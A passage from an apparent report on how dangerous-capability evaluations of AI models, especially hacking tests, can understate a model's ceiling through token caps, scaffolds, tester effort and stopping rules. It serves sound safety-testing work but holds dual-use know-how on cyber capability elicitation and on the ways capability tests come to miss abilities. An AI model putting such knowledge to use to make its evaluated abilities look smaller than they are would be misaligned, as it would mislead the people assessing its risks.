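With numbers this small, chance strongly affects the verdict. If the true gain on the capture-the-flag tasks were 2 points per tenfold increase, twice the limit, a model would still have at most one late success about 37% of the time and would be judged flat. On FrontierMath, seeing no late successes in 60 trajectories is compatible with a late-success rate of nearly 5%, since the chance of seeing none at a 5% rate is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A rate of 5% in the last doubling would mean a slope of more than 16 points per tenfold increase, steeper than the average gain McFadyen and colleagues measured on that benchmark.

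These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is larger. To be 95% confident that the gain in the last doubling was under 0.30 points, a tester would need about 1,000 trajectories with no late successes. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking attempt with a 50-million-token limit, so 1,000 would cost about $10,000 per model. A government institute or a large developer could afford this, but it is far more testing than five attempts at each of 12 problems.

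### Attempts that end before the cap

A large budget matters only if the model uses it. To save money, McFadyen and colleagues had a second language model end an attempt once three successive answers were essentially the same. Without feedback, every HealthBench attempt ended this way, as did 98% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. The right-hand end of those curves therefore depends on the few attempts still running, and on HealthBench there were none. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used the full budget, and it was the only one of the five benchmarks on which every model was still improving.

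The models may have had nothing new to try, in which case the flat curves fairly represent performance in that set-up. But the experiment provides little evidence of what a model would do if it actually used 10 million tokens to work on a medical question.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, has a milder version of the same problem. Its testers capped spending at $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task, and at the highest cap the models used 64.7% of the money on average. Raising the cap raised scores, but under any one cap, models scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens, because they worked longest on the hardest tasks. A plot of tokens against success across tasks would therefore wrongly suggest that extra computation lowers scores.

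### What large budgets added in the hacking tests

For several years, it was reasonable to test models with small budgets. According to AISI, many models used to plateau quickly because they lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long stretches, so more tokens mostly added cost. That changed with the models released around November 2025. AISI and the security company Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far above the usual limits. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

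AISI cautions that the tests covered only hacking, that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the positions of the plateaus might shift with more data. AISI also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used the extra budget.

AISI found the same pattern on longer tasks when it tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated network attacks, including The Last Ones. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of tokens, with no plateau in the range tested, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. An attacker would need only a larger budget, and no particular skill, to obtain this improvement.

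### The effect on time horizons

AISI measures a model's ability by its 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Task length is how long the task would take a skilled person. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models at that budget had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

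AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens on purpose, although it knows that this is too few. A constant cap lets AISI compare models from different dates, and without one, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and on the sixth after AISI removed the cap. A token budget chosen to track a trend can therefore be wrong for finding a ceiling, even on the same tasks.

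AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models at the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the past year, the estimated trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third.

The 14-hour figure is rough. In AISI's earlier account of the same suite, the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task. The direction of the change is much better supported than its size.

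Budgets affect horizons because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI and METR data on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks show this relationship even when only the successful run that used the fewest tokens is counted for each task. AISI fitted a power law in which the tokens needed grow as human time to the power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long would need five to ten times as many tokens. Under a fixed cap, models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

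The exponent is less certain than the general relationship. AISI also offers a rule of thumb that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a sixtyfold increase in time implies an exponent of about 1.7. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found that a tenfold longer horizon went with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. That is an exponent of 1.2, which falls in between.

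The choice of exponent affects whether the token budget appears to limit a model. With an exponent of 1.0, twenty times as many tokens should cover tasks twenty times as long. AISI's estimate of the horizon rose only sevenfold, so something other than the budget would have to be limiting the models. With an exponent of 1.7, the budget alone would explain nearly all of the sevenfold rise, and more tokens should keep extending the horizon. AISI has not yet published the full analysis behind its fit.

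### Two models that flattened early

The joint exercise described by Seah and colleagues had very different results. Testers ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench and Intercode with limits of 2.5 million or 5 million tokens, then used the same runs to calculate results for limits as low as 10,000 tokens. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens on both benchmarks. Model F succeeded in over half of its Intercode attempts within 125,000 tokens.

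Doubling the token limit hardly changed Model E's success rate, even though the model ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. Seah and colleagues conclude that it was spending its tokens unproductively. Model F reached the limit on only 19% of its Cybench failures. It usually called a tool that let it give up, and a larger limit cannot help much if the model abandons the task early.

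Model E constantly hit the token limit but gained almost nothing from a larger budget, so the share of attempts that hit the limit is a poor test of whether the budget is large enough. Late successes on even a few hard tasks would be better evidence that the budget was limiting performance. Still, the exercise stopped at 5 million tokens, so its curve would not have shown successes on any tasks that needed between 10 million and 50 million, as some did in AISI's tests.

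Newer curves suggest that the early plateau was due more to the models than to the tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success on Cybench against the number of tool calls. Most models levelled off within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new challenges after more than 800. On offensive tasks, a cheap model can make up for weaker individual steps by taking many more of them. This did not hold in a defensive test in which agents investigated security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on that test, using roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek runs.

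### Newer models and tasks that answer back

Model generation accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how steeply each curve rose once a model had begun to solve tasks, and found that newer models gained more from extra tokens only on some kinds of task. The rank correlation between steepness and release date, which equals 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

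The study also examined where the improvement came from. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks that could be analysed this way, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, however, token use did not fall significantly. This matters for choosing a token cap because tasks that only a new model can solve are often hard, and a budget that was ample for last year's tasks may cut those attempts short.

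The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. The largest useful token budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A tester should therefore expect the next model's curve to level off later, if it levels off within the test at all, but cannot assume that it will be steeper.

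Feedback from the task is probably the other main factor. A hacking agent quickly finds out whether an exploit worked, and a coding agent can run its code. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where agents can check their work and recover from errors, and little where feedback is weak or absent, as on HealthBench. Results from Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation. Between the usual budget and the cap, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. The smaller gain is the fairer estimate for someone using the model on questions nobody has answered yet, because the model would not get that feedback.

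### One long attempt or ten short ones

A tester with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or divide them among ten attempts of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two options using their existing trajectories, and scored the ten attempts with pass@10.

Going from one attempt to ten raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if it beat the median score. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts added only about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the cap, because a short attempt on these tasks rarely gets far enough to succeed. The three newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath when they split the budget across several attempts.

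On HealthBench, the success rate plateaued as attempts got longer, with a token curve as flat as any in the study, yet dividing the same tokens among ten attempts raised it by 28 points. This makes HealthBench a difficult case for anyone relying on a plateau, although the gain helps only a user who can tell which answer is best.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how the quality of agents' solutions changed as they spent more tokens on open-ended tasks, in which a solution can always be improved. The agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Past human contestants, by contrast, kept improving at an increasing rate. The paper identifies the point at which returns fall off and uses it to decide when to start a new session. A tester who sees progress slow at that point has reason to try restarting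 before concluding that the model has reached its limit.

### Reporting the score at a plateau

One common way to reduce all this to a single number is to report what METR calls the "score at practical plateau". The tester raises spending until the score levels off, then reports that score. If scores reliably level off at a fairly low cost, that number is enough for most purposes, and it hardly matters exactly where the tester stopped. METR's 2025 paper on time horizons relied on this approach, stating that the models it tested had token limits high enough to reach a plateau.

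Such a claim needs to be rechecked for each new model. AISI's account of the models before November 2025 makes METR's statement plausible for its time, but the same limits might stop a newer model while its score is still rising. METR suggests also reporting the slope when a curve does not level off, since a score at one arbitrary budget then reflects the budget as much as the model.

Other definitions of a plateau can lead to different conclusions about the same curve. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) looks for the smallest token budget at and above which a model achieves at least 95% of its uncapped accuracy. On two sets of fairly routine maths problems, this budget was 256 tokens, the smallest tested. On the much harder AIME competition problems, no such budget existed because accuracy never settled.

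This definition works for short maths answers, where removing the cap is practical. It would be unsafe to use it for long agent tasks with the score at the largest budget in place of the uncapped score. For example, a model that scores 50% at a largest budget of 50 million tokens, and is gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase, would have passed 95% of that score, or 47.5%, at about 28 million tokens. Its curve would count as saturated, although its slope is ten times the limit that McFadyen and colleagues use.

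Readers can apply these definitions only if testers publish enough of the curve, and few do. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, including developers' own announcements, and 42 of them did not state a token budget. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against computation. Brown also proposed revising developers' preparedness frameworks to account for users who can spend heavily. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets beyond which a model stops being able to solve new tasks.

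## What do new scaffolds and more tester effort reveal?

Extra attempts and extra tokens give a model more of the same resource. A 10-million-token attempt contains a 5-million-token attempt, so one batch of runs is enough to plot the score at every budget up to the largest. Scaffolds can't be ordered by amount, since nobody can say whether a debugger is "more" scaffold than a file for the model's notes. Each scaffold also needs its own runs, and a new one may lower the score.

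A tester can still draw a curve by plotting the best score so far against the number of variants tried, or against the hours spent building them. An invented log for the practice servers, with 1 million tokens per attempt throughout, might look like this:

| Variant, in the order tried | Total hours | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Reworded prompt | 5 | 14 | 15 |
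| Instruction to plan first | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| File for the model's notes | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Second copy of the model as critic | 40 | 14 | 15 |
| Debugger | 50 | 45 | 45 |

The curve is flat for 40 hours and then jumps by 30 points. If the tester had built the debugger first, the same variants would have produced a jump in the first ten hours and then 40 flat hours, which looks much more like a ceiling. The tester can remove the effect of order by averaging over every possible order of the six variants. The average best score then rises by about 5 points per variant, from 20 after one to 45 after six, without leveling off, because the debugger supplied the whole gain and could have come at any point.

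This averaging relies on the strong assumption that the next idea comes from the same pool as the first six. Later ideas may be worse, because testers usually start with the ones they think are most promising, or better, because testers learn from failed attempts what the model lacks.

Once the model has a debugger, the tester also needs a new curve of performance against tokens and attempts, because the earlier measurements describe the model without a debugger. A planning step that was useless before may help now that the model can act on its plan.

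### Changing the rules of the test

Some of the easiest variants to set up change the rules of the test but not the scaffold's tools. Many benchmarks accept one answer per attempt, but McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999, then compared the success rate at the first submission with the highest rate reached. Scores rose by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, just over 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 10.4 on TerminalBench, and 6.4 on FrontierMath.

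On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the token cap added only 0.3 points. A tester who accepted one answer per attempt might have seen an equally flat token curve, but with scores up to 14 points lower. Models made 90% of the gain from extra answers within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

Telling the model whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether the model eventually succeeded. Even the gains without feedback are generous, because a task counts as solved if any submitted answer is correct. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic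 when an outside check already exists, such as running code.

Whether one long attempt or ten short ones works better depends on the total token budget. Ten short attempts began to outperform one long attempt at about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at millions of tokens on the other three benchmarks. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget on all five benchmarks, and less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, though these trends rest on six models. The protocol that worked best for last year's model may therefore be the wrong one for a newer model.

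### How far a scaffold can move the score

Researchers used to estimate the value of scaffolds mostly by comparing them with extra training. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues summarise Davidson and colleagues (2023) as finding that some techniques applied after training, including scaffolds, improved models as much as 10 to 100 times the pre-training computation would. The AI Security Institute cites a lower range of five to twenty times. Both ranges are too wide to help a tester decide when to stop, and the 2023 work predates the models and scaffolds now in use.

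A more direct comparison holds the model fixed. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a simple scaffold. On a public leaderboard open to any team, the best scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%, nearly double. But the leading scaffolds often used more inference compute and built in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug and writing test cases. Part of the 29-point gap may therefore not carry over to other software work.

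*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. The first, ReAct, is little more than the basic loop of acting and checking the result. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a plan and then carried it out. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points excluding runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 points counting those runs as failures. For GPT-5.5 the difference was 6 points.

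Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the data went against this. With the faulty runs excluded, the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from the elaborate scaffolds on the harder questions.

The study is a single-author preprint, and its comparison is confounded. ReAct had a different set of tools from the other two, and all the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so a planning step may have supplied thinking that they would have done unprompted with it on. Small gaps also mean little, because noise alone will produce some difference between the best and worst of three scores.

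METR (2026) found almost no difference in time horizon between its general-purpose scaffolds and Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, though many people expected one. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

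One explanation is that engineers designed these products for a different kind of work. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's tasks run without a human. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, even though no user was there to reply. Engineering hours are therefore a poor measure of elicitation effort unless the engineers were working on the kind of task being tested. METR also reports preliminary signs that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so evaluators may have to search for a good scaffold again for each model.

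### Small changes that make no difference

In the joint exercise of government testers, Seah and colleagues tried changing the prompt and removing tools. They wrote several prompts, tried them on model E, and chose two to test on models E and F. One asked for more explicit reasoning, and the other combined step-by-step instructions with a worked example. Neither improved on the original. On Intercode, model E's success rate fell from 67.5% with the original prompt to 62.0% and 62.8% with the new ones, and model F's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8%. The prompts had no significant effect in a statistical model fitted to all the variations.

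Removing the tool for running Python or the one for running shell commands also had no significant effect, although the raw scores dipped. The software was still installed on the machine, so the agents could find workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line. On Intercode, working without the Python tool raised token use 13-fold for model E and 120-fold for model F. Under a tight token cap, removing the tool might have made the models look much less skilled.

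Several changes to the scaffold left the score unchanged, but this does not establish a plateau. Removing a tool can only show whether the model needed it, not whether a new tool would help. The new prompts were small variations on the old one and shared its weaknesses. If one scaffold idea in ten would produce a large jump, a tester who tries two ideas at random will miss all of them 81% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% would take 29 ideas, and rewordings of one prompt would not count as separate ideas.

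Seah and colleagues similarly note that a broader set of tools appears to improve performance. For future exercises, they propose more disruptive changes, such as removing Python from the machine altogether.

### Score against hours of expert work

The most useful curve for deciding when to stop testing would plot the best score against hours of skilled work, but few if any such curves have been published. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, hypothesizes that success rises with scaffold complexity, steeply at first and more gradually later, but does not measure this relationship.

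The closest thing to a measurement of what scaffold work adds is several years old. METR (2024) tested four versions of its scaffold, spanning about a year of development, on 195 tasks held out from that development. GPT-4 scored 30% with the simplest version and 38% with the most elaborate, which generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. Each score had a margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors are independent, the gain from a year's work could have been anywhere from nothing to 16 points.

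The developer's training had a much larger effect. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 scored 5% as a raw pretrained model and 30% after OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 25-point gap probably overstates the effect of training. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once a developer has fine-tuned it competently, but still expected substantial headroom. The SWE-Bench Verified result suggests that this caution was justified. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's restricted service, and a tester with full access to the weights might have found more ability.

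Testers rarely report effort alongside scores, even when they know it. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and did lighter elicitation on the rest. Readers can tell from this that they shouldn't compare the models too closely, but they would need scores from several points during those weeks to plot a curve of score against effort.

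The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol could supply part of the record. Under it, researchers are expected to choose a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of development, and report both positive and negative results. The institute wants negative results reported so that colleagues don't repeat work that failed. An effort curve needs them too, because a team that logs only its successes will show steady progress and no flat stretches. The protocol also covers fixing egregious failures and trying every prompt technique that might help. The institute describes the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms, and deciding that no techniques are left to try is surely one of those parts.

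### Letting a model build the scaffold

Automated search makes tester effort easier to measure, because a model can build a scaffold many times from the same starting point. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, answer theory-of-mind questions, which ask what a character in a story knows, believes or wants. Each builder could test and revise its scaffold on 195 sample questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% without a scaffold, 76.3% on average over 57 builds, and 91.2% with the best scaffold.

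The builder, Claude Opus 4.7, made six builds at each of four reasoning-effort settings. The average scores were 71.1%, 79.3%, 80.7% and 85.6%. A tester who stopped after the third setting, which gained only 1.4 points over the second, would have missed a further 4.9 points. That small gain may be partly chance, because scores within a setting varied by several points. The settings are also labels rather than measured amounts of work. Still, these results are the closest available equivalent to a curve of scores against expert hours, and the scores had not levelled off by the fourth setting.

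The number of times a builder tested its scaffold on the sample questions had almost no relation to the final score (correlation 0.17). The instructions encouraged builders to test sparingly, and they averaged about five tests, so this result may not hold for much longer searches. The builder's quality mattered far more, with average scores ranging from 56.3% when Grok-0.1 was the builder to 87.5% when GPT-5.5 was. If an automated search levels off, the limit may be the builder, and a better one released a few months later could raise the same model's score.

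Scaffold scores also depend on luck. In one setting, scores from three builds by the same builder differed by up to 20 points. If a team builds only one scaffold and reports its score, another build could have scored much higher or lower.

A scaffold designed by human researchers scored 93.9%, while the best automated scaffold scored 91.2%. The human-designed scaffold did better on three of the four question sets, and the best automated one did better on the fourth. A tester with only the automated results might have concluded that the model could score no higher than 91.2%.

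### Why the winning variant looks too good

Picking the best of many variants creates a selection error. Suppose a tester tries 20 scaffolds on the 100 practice servers, with one attempt per server, and every attempt has a 15% chance of success whichever scaffold the model uses. Each score will vary around 15 with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 22 on average. With 100 such scaffolds, the highest will be about 24 on average. The best score so far tends to rise as the tester tries more scaffolds, even though none of them improves the model's performance.

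Rerunning the winning scaffold on the same servers removes this kind of error, and its score should fall back to about 15. But a rerun doesn't remove the error that comes from tailoring the scaffold to those servers. If the tester notices that many of the 100 servers have default passwords and tells the model to try those first, the gain is real on these servers but may vanish on others. To detect this, the tester has to set some servers aside at the start and test the chosen scaffold on them at the end.

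Qian and colleagues measured the combined error by comparing the best score on the 195 sample questions with the score on the full set of 3,900. The sample score was higher by 2.1 points on average, and by 4.8 points for GPT-5.5, the strongest builder. The full set appears to include the sample questions, but they are only 5% of it, so the overlap hardly affects the gap.

A small gap does not rule out tailoring, because the sample and the full set came from the same four benchmarks. Builders found that one of these, BigToM, was so regular that ordinary code could answer about 94% of its questions. In one build, code answered essentially all 3,900 questions and scored 87.9%, while GPT-5.4-mini did almost nothing, so the score measures the scaffold rather than the model. A human tester can make the same mistake by writing the break-in method into the scaffold. A quick check is to run the scaffold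 with a much weaker model. If the score barely falls, it must come mostly from the scaffold.

With one attempt at each of 50 held-out servers, a score of 15 has a margin of about 10 points, which would be enough to confirm the gain from the debugger but not a 3-point improvement. If the tester also checks every new variant against the held-out tasks and keeps the best, those tasks become part of the search and the selection error returns.

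### What two teams can learn from their overlap

A single team cannot easily tell how much it has missed, but two teams that work separately can make an estimate. Suppose an automated search finds ways into 40 of the 100 practice servers and a human team finds ways into 30, with 24 in common. The human team found 24 of the automated team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the servers within the model's reach, its 30 servers imply a total of 50:

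estimated total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the teams broke into 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 servers, so about 4 remain unfound. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of a fish population by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. It resembles the Good–Turing estimate, but uses the overlap between two teams' methods rather than repeated attempts with one method.

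The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The usual formula gives a 95% range of roughly 45 to 55, and the teams have already found 46 between them. If the danger mark is 50 servers, their combined total is below it but the estimate is exactly on it, so neither team could safely report that the model falls short of the mark.

Shared methods make the estimate too low. If both teams give the model the same tools and read the same papers, they will find the same servers and miss the same ones, and the large overlap will suggest that little remains. Differences in difficulty also lower the estimate, even when the teams share nothing. Suppose 100 servers are within reach, 45 easy and 55 hard. The automated search finds 36 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones, while the human team finds 27 and 3. The totals are again 40 and 30, and chance alone would produce an overlap of about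 22, so the formula gives about 55, little more than half the true figure. If the teams divide the work between them, they overlap less than chance would predict and the estimate comes out too high.

Different scaffolds seem to correct different errors. The strongest automated scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' study each corrected 83% of GPT-5.4-mini's original errors on average, and together they corrected 97%. Some of the gain is probably luck, because many questions had only two or three possible answers and the combined figure counts a question as corrected if any scaffold got it right. Break-ins are harder to achieve by guessing, so overlap between teams would be more informative there.

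The two teams must also keep their results from each other until both have finished. This conflicts with the AI Security Institute's practice of sharing results to prevent duplicated effort, because capture–recapture depends on that duplication. To do both, an institute would have to keep one team outside the shared record and pay for it to repeat some of the failures.

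## Which stopping rules exist, and what does each one decide?

A tester who has estimated how much a search has missed still has to decide whether to continue. A stopping rule settles this in advance with a quantity to track, such as the width of an interval or the slope of a curve, and a value at which testing ends. Most published rules track how precisely the tester knows a score, and very few concern how high the score could go.

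### Stopping when the score is precise

Optstop, the AI Security Institute software that Pilditch describes, applies a precision rule at two levels. It stops sending attempts to a single task, such as server 12, once the credible interval for the model's success rate on that task is narrower than the tester requires. It stops all testing in a grouping, usually one model on one set of tasks, once the interval for the average across the whole set is narrow enough, even if the model has never tried some of the tasks.

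At the upper level, optstop uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to combine tasks that have had different numbers of attempts. The Bayesian model treats each server's success rate as a draw from a population of rates, and estimates the population and the individual rates together. If the AI model breaks into server 12 on both of its first two attempts while the average over all servers is 15%, the estimate for server 12 will lie between 15% and 100%. Further successes move it towards 100%.

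Optstop has a second trigger, called stabilisation, for intervals that narrow too slowly to reach the required width. The software fits a straight line to the latest interval widths (15 by default) and stops the evaluation when the line is almost level and not becoming steeper. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the evaluation runs to its planned end if neither trigger fires.

Pilditch ran nine trials in which the software recorded where it would have stopped but let the evaluation finish, so the early and full scores came from the same data. Each trial had about 2,000 planned attempts, ten at each of about 200 items. Early stopping would have saved 57% to 97% of them, and the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The precision rule accounted for every early stop, as the stabilisation rule would not have triggered in any trial under the default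 settings. When Pilditch loosened the stabilisation rule's slope condition a hundredfold on synthetic data, the rule stopped testing after 19% to 25% of the attempts, whatever width the tester had asked for.

These savings are real for a tester who wants an average score, but stopping early removes evidence about whether the model can solve a problem at all. On maths problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about 5% of the time, optstop would have stopped after 318 attempts, or fewer than two per problem. A model that can solve a problem one time in ten will fail two attempts in a row 81% of the time. In one of the trials on writing tasks, testing would have ended after 54 attempts, with 146 of the 200 items untried.

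Optstop has a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the required width, so a 5-point requirement effectively becomes a 1-point requirement. For a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, the standard formula gives a 5-point interval after about 40 attempts and a 1-point interval after about 940. The chance of seeing at least one success rises from 18% in 40 attempts to 99% in 940.

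The evidence for this safeguard is thin. No model in the nine trials scored below 1%, so the safeguard never switched on. In a separate test on synthetic data with a success rate of 0.65%, optstop stopped after 120 attempts without the safeguard and estimated the rate at 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had set the safeguard to switch on below 10% instead of the default 1%. Because the 2.7% estimate is above 1%, the safeguard might not have switched on at the default setting.

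The intervals can also contain the true value less often than their stated probability. In Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal 94% probability of containing the true value did so about 80% of the time. When the true success rate was exactly zero, they never contained it, although the estimates were off by less than a point on average.

### Stopping when the data settle a question

Sequential testing means examining data as they arrive and stopping once they settle a question. The statistician Abraham Wald pioneered it for quality control, and researchers use it to end clinical trials early. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI models. The paper's software runs a model on a batch of examples, checks the results, and either stops or runs another batch. The tester chooses among six stopping conditions. Some suit comparisons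 between two models, such as stopping when the difference is statistically significant or when it is too small to matter.

The other conditions apply to a single model, and they behave differently on the practice servers. Suppose the model's score stays at 20 and the tester uses 95% intervals.

- **Minimum detectable effect.** The tester states the smallest difference that would matter and stops when the margin of error is that small. If 5 points would matter, about 250 attempts are enough.
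- **Threshold crossing.** The tester stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the danger mark of 50. Four successes in 20 attempts give an interval of roughly 6% to 44%, so 20 attempts could be enough.
- **Diminishing returns.** The tester stops when another batch adds too little precision, say less than 0.1 points per 100 attempts. The margin is 2.26 points after 1,200 attempts and 2.17 after 1,300, so testing ends at 1,300.

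The diminishing-returns condition detects only a plateau in precision, despite its name. Any model scoring about 20 would trigger it at about 1,300 attempts, including one whose score would double with a debugger.

Arviv and colleagues tried their method on records of 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping at a margin of 2.5 points reduced testing by 80%, while stopping on diminishing returns reduced it by 44%, with a loss of only 0.13 points of precision. The method also continues testing when a comparison is close, and it reliably distinguished the models in 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples.

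Threshold crossing comes closest to answering the question a safety test is meant to answer, but it ends testing soonest for the models that score lowest. Arviv and colleagues used it to discard 86 models that were clearly below 60 points. That is sensible for a developer choosing among candidates, because wrongly discarding one does little harm. On the practice servers, however, a model might score low because the scaffold lacks a tool, and the rule could end the test after 20 attempts, before anyone had read the failed attempts.

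*Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* proposes a related rule for comparing several models, prompts or settings when every query costs money. The rule directs queries to wherever the expected information is worth most and recommends when to stop. A tester with 20 scaffolds could use it to find the best one cheaply, but would learn nothing from it about scaffolds that nobody had written.

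### Stopping when the curve is flat

A slope threshold is the simplest ceiling rule. The tester stops when the gain per tenfold increase in tokens falls below a limit, such as the one point McFadyen and colleagues use. The practice-server curve falls below this limit at 10 million tokens. The rule decides whether more of the same effort still brings a worthwhile gain under this set-up.

The rule fails on the lower flat part of an S-shaped curve. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the curve between those points is straight on a logarithmic token axis, the model gains about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and extending the line backwards gives a score of zero at about 1 million. A tester with a cap of 1 million would therefore measure zero at both the cap and half the cap, calculate a slope of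 zero, and stop. A positive control would help, because a model known to have the skill would also score zero if the cap were too low for any model to succeed.

### Stopping where success is cheapest

*When Success Rates Mislead*, by the security company Irregular, proposes measuring expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On a challenge involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat such challenges as practically solved, because an attacker who can keep trying can afford the failures.

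AISI suggests using this measure to choose a token budget. The cost per success is high at a very low limit, because few attempts succeed, and at a very high limit, because hopeless attempts keep running, so it reaches a minimum somewhere in between. On Irregular's harder challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while the average for all runs was $40.18 because failed runs continued to the limit. A lower limit would reduce that waste, but it would also cut off the slowest successes, which matter most to a tester looking for a ceiling.

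The cheapest budget and the ceiling can be far apart. Suppose a model scores zero at 100,000 tokens, gains 10 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, and uses its whole budget on every attempt.

| Token limit | Score | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 1.8% | 8.5 million |
| 270,000 | 4.3% | 6.3 million |
| 1 million | 10% | 10 million |
| 10 million | 20% | 50 million |
| 100 million | 30% | 333 million |

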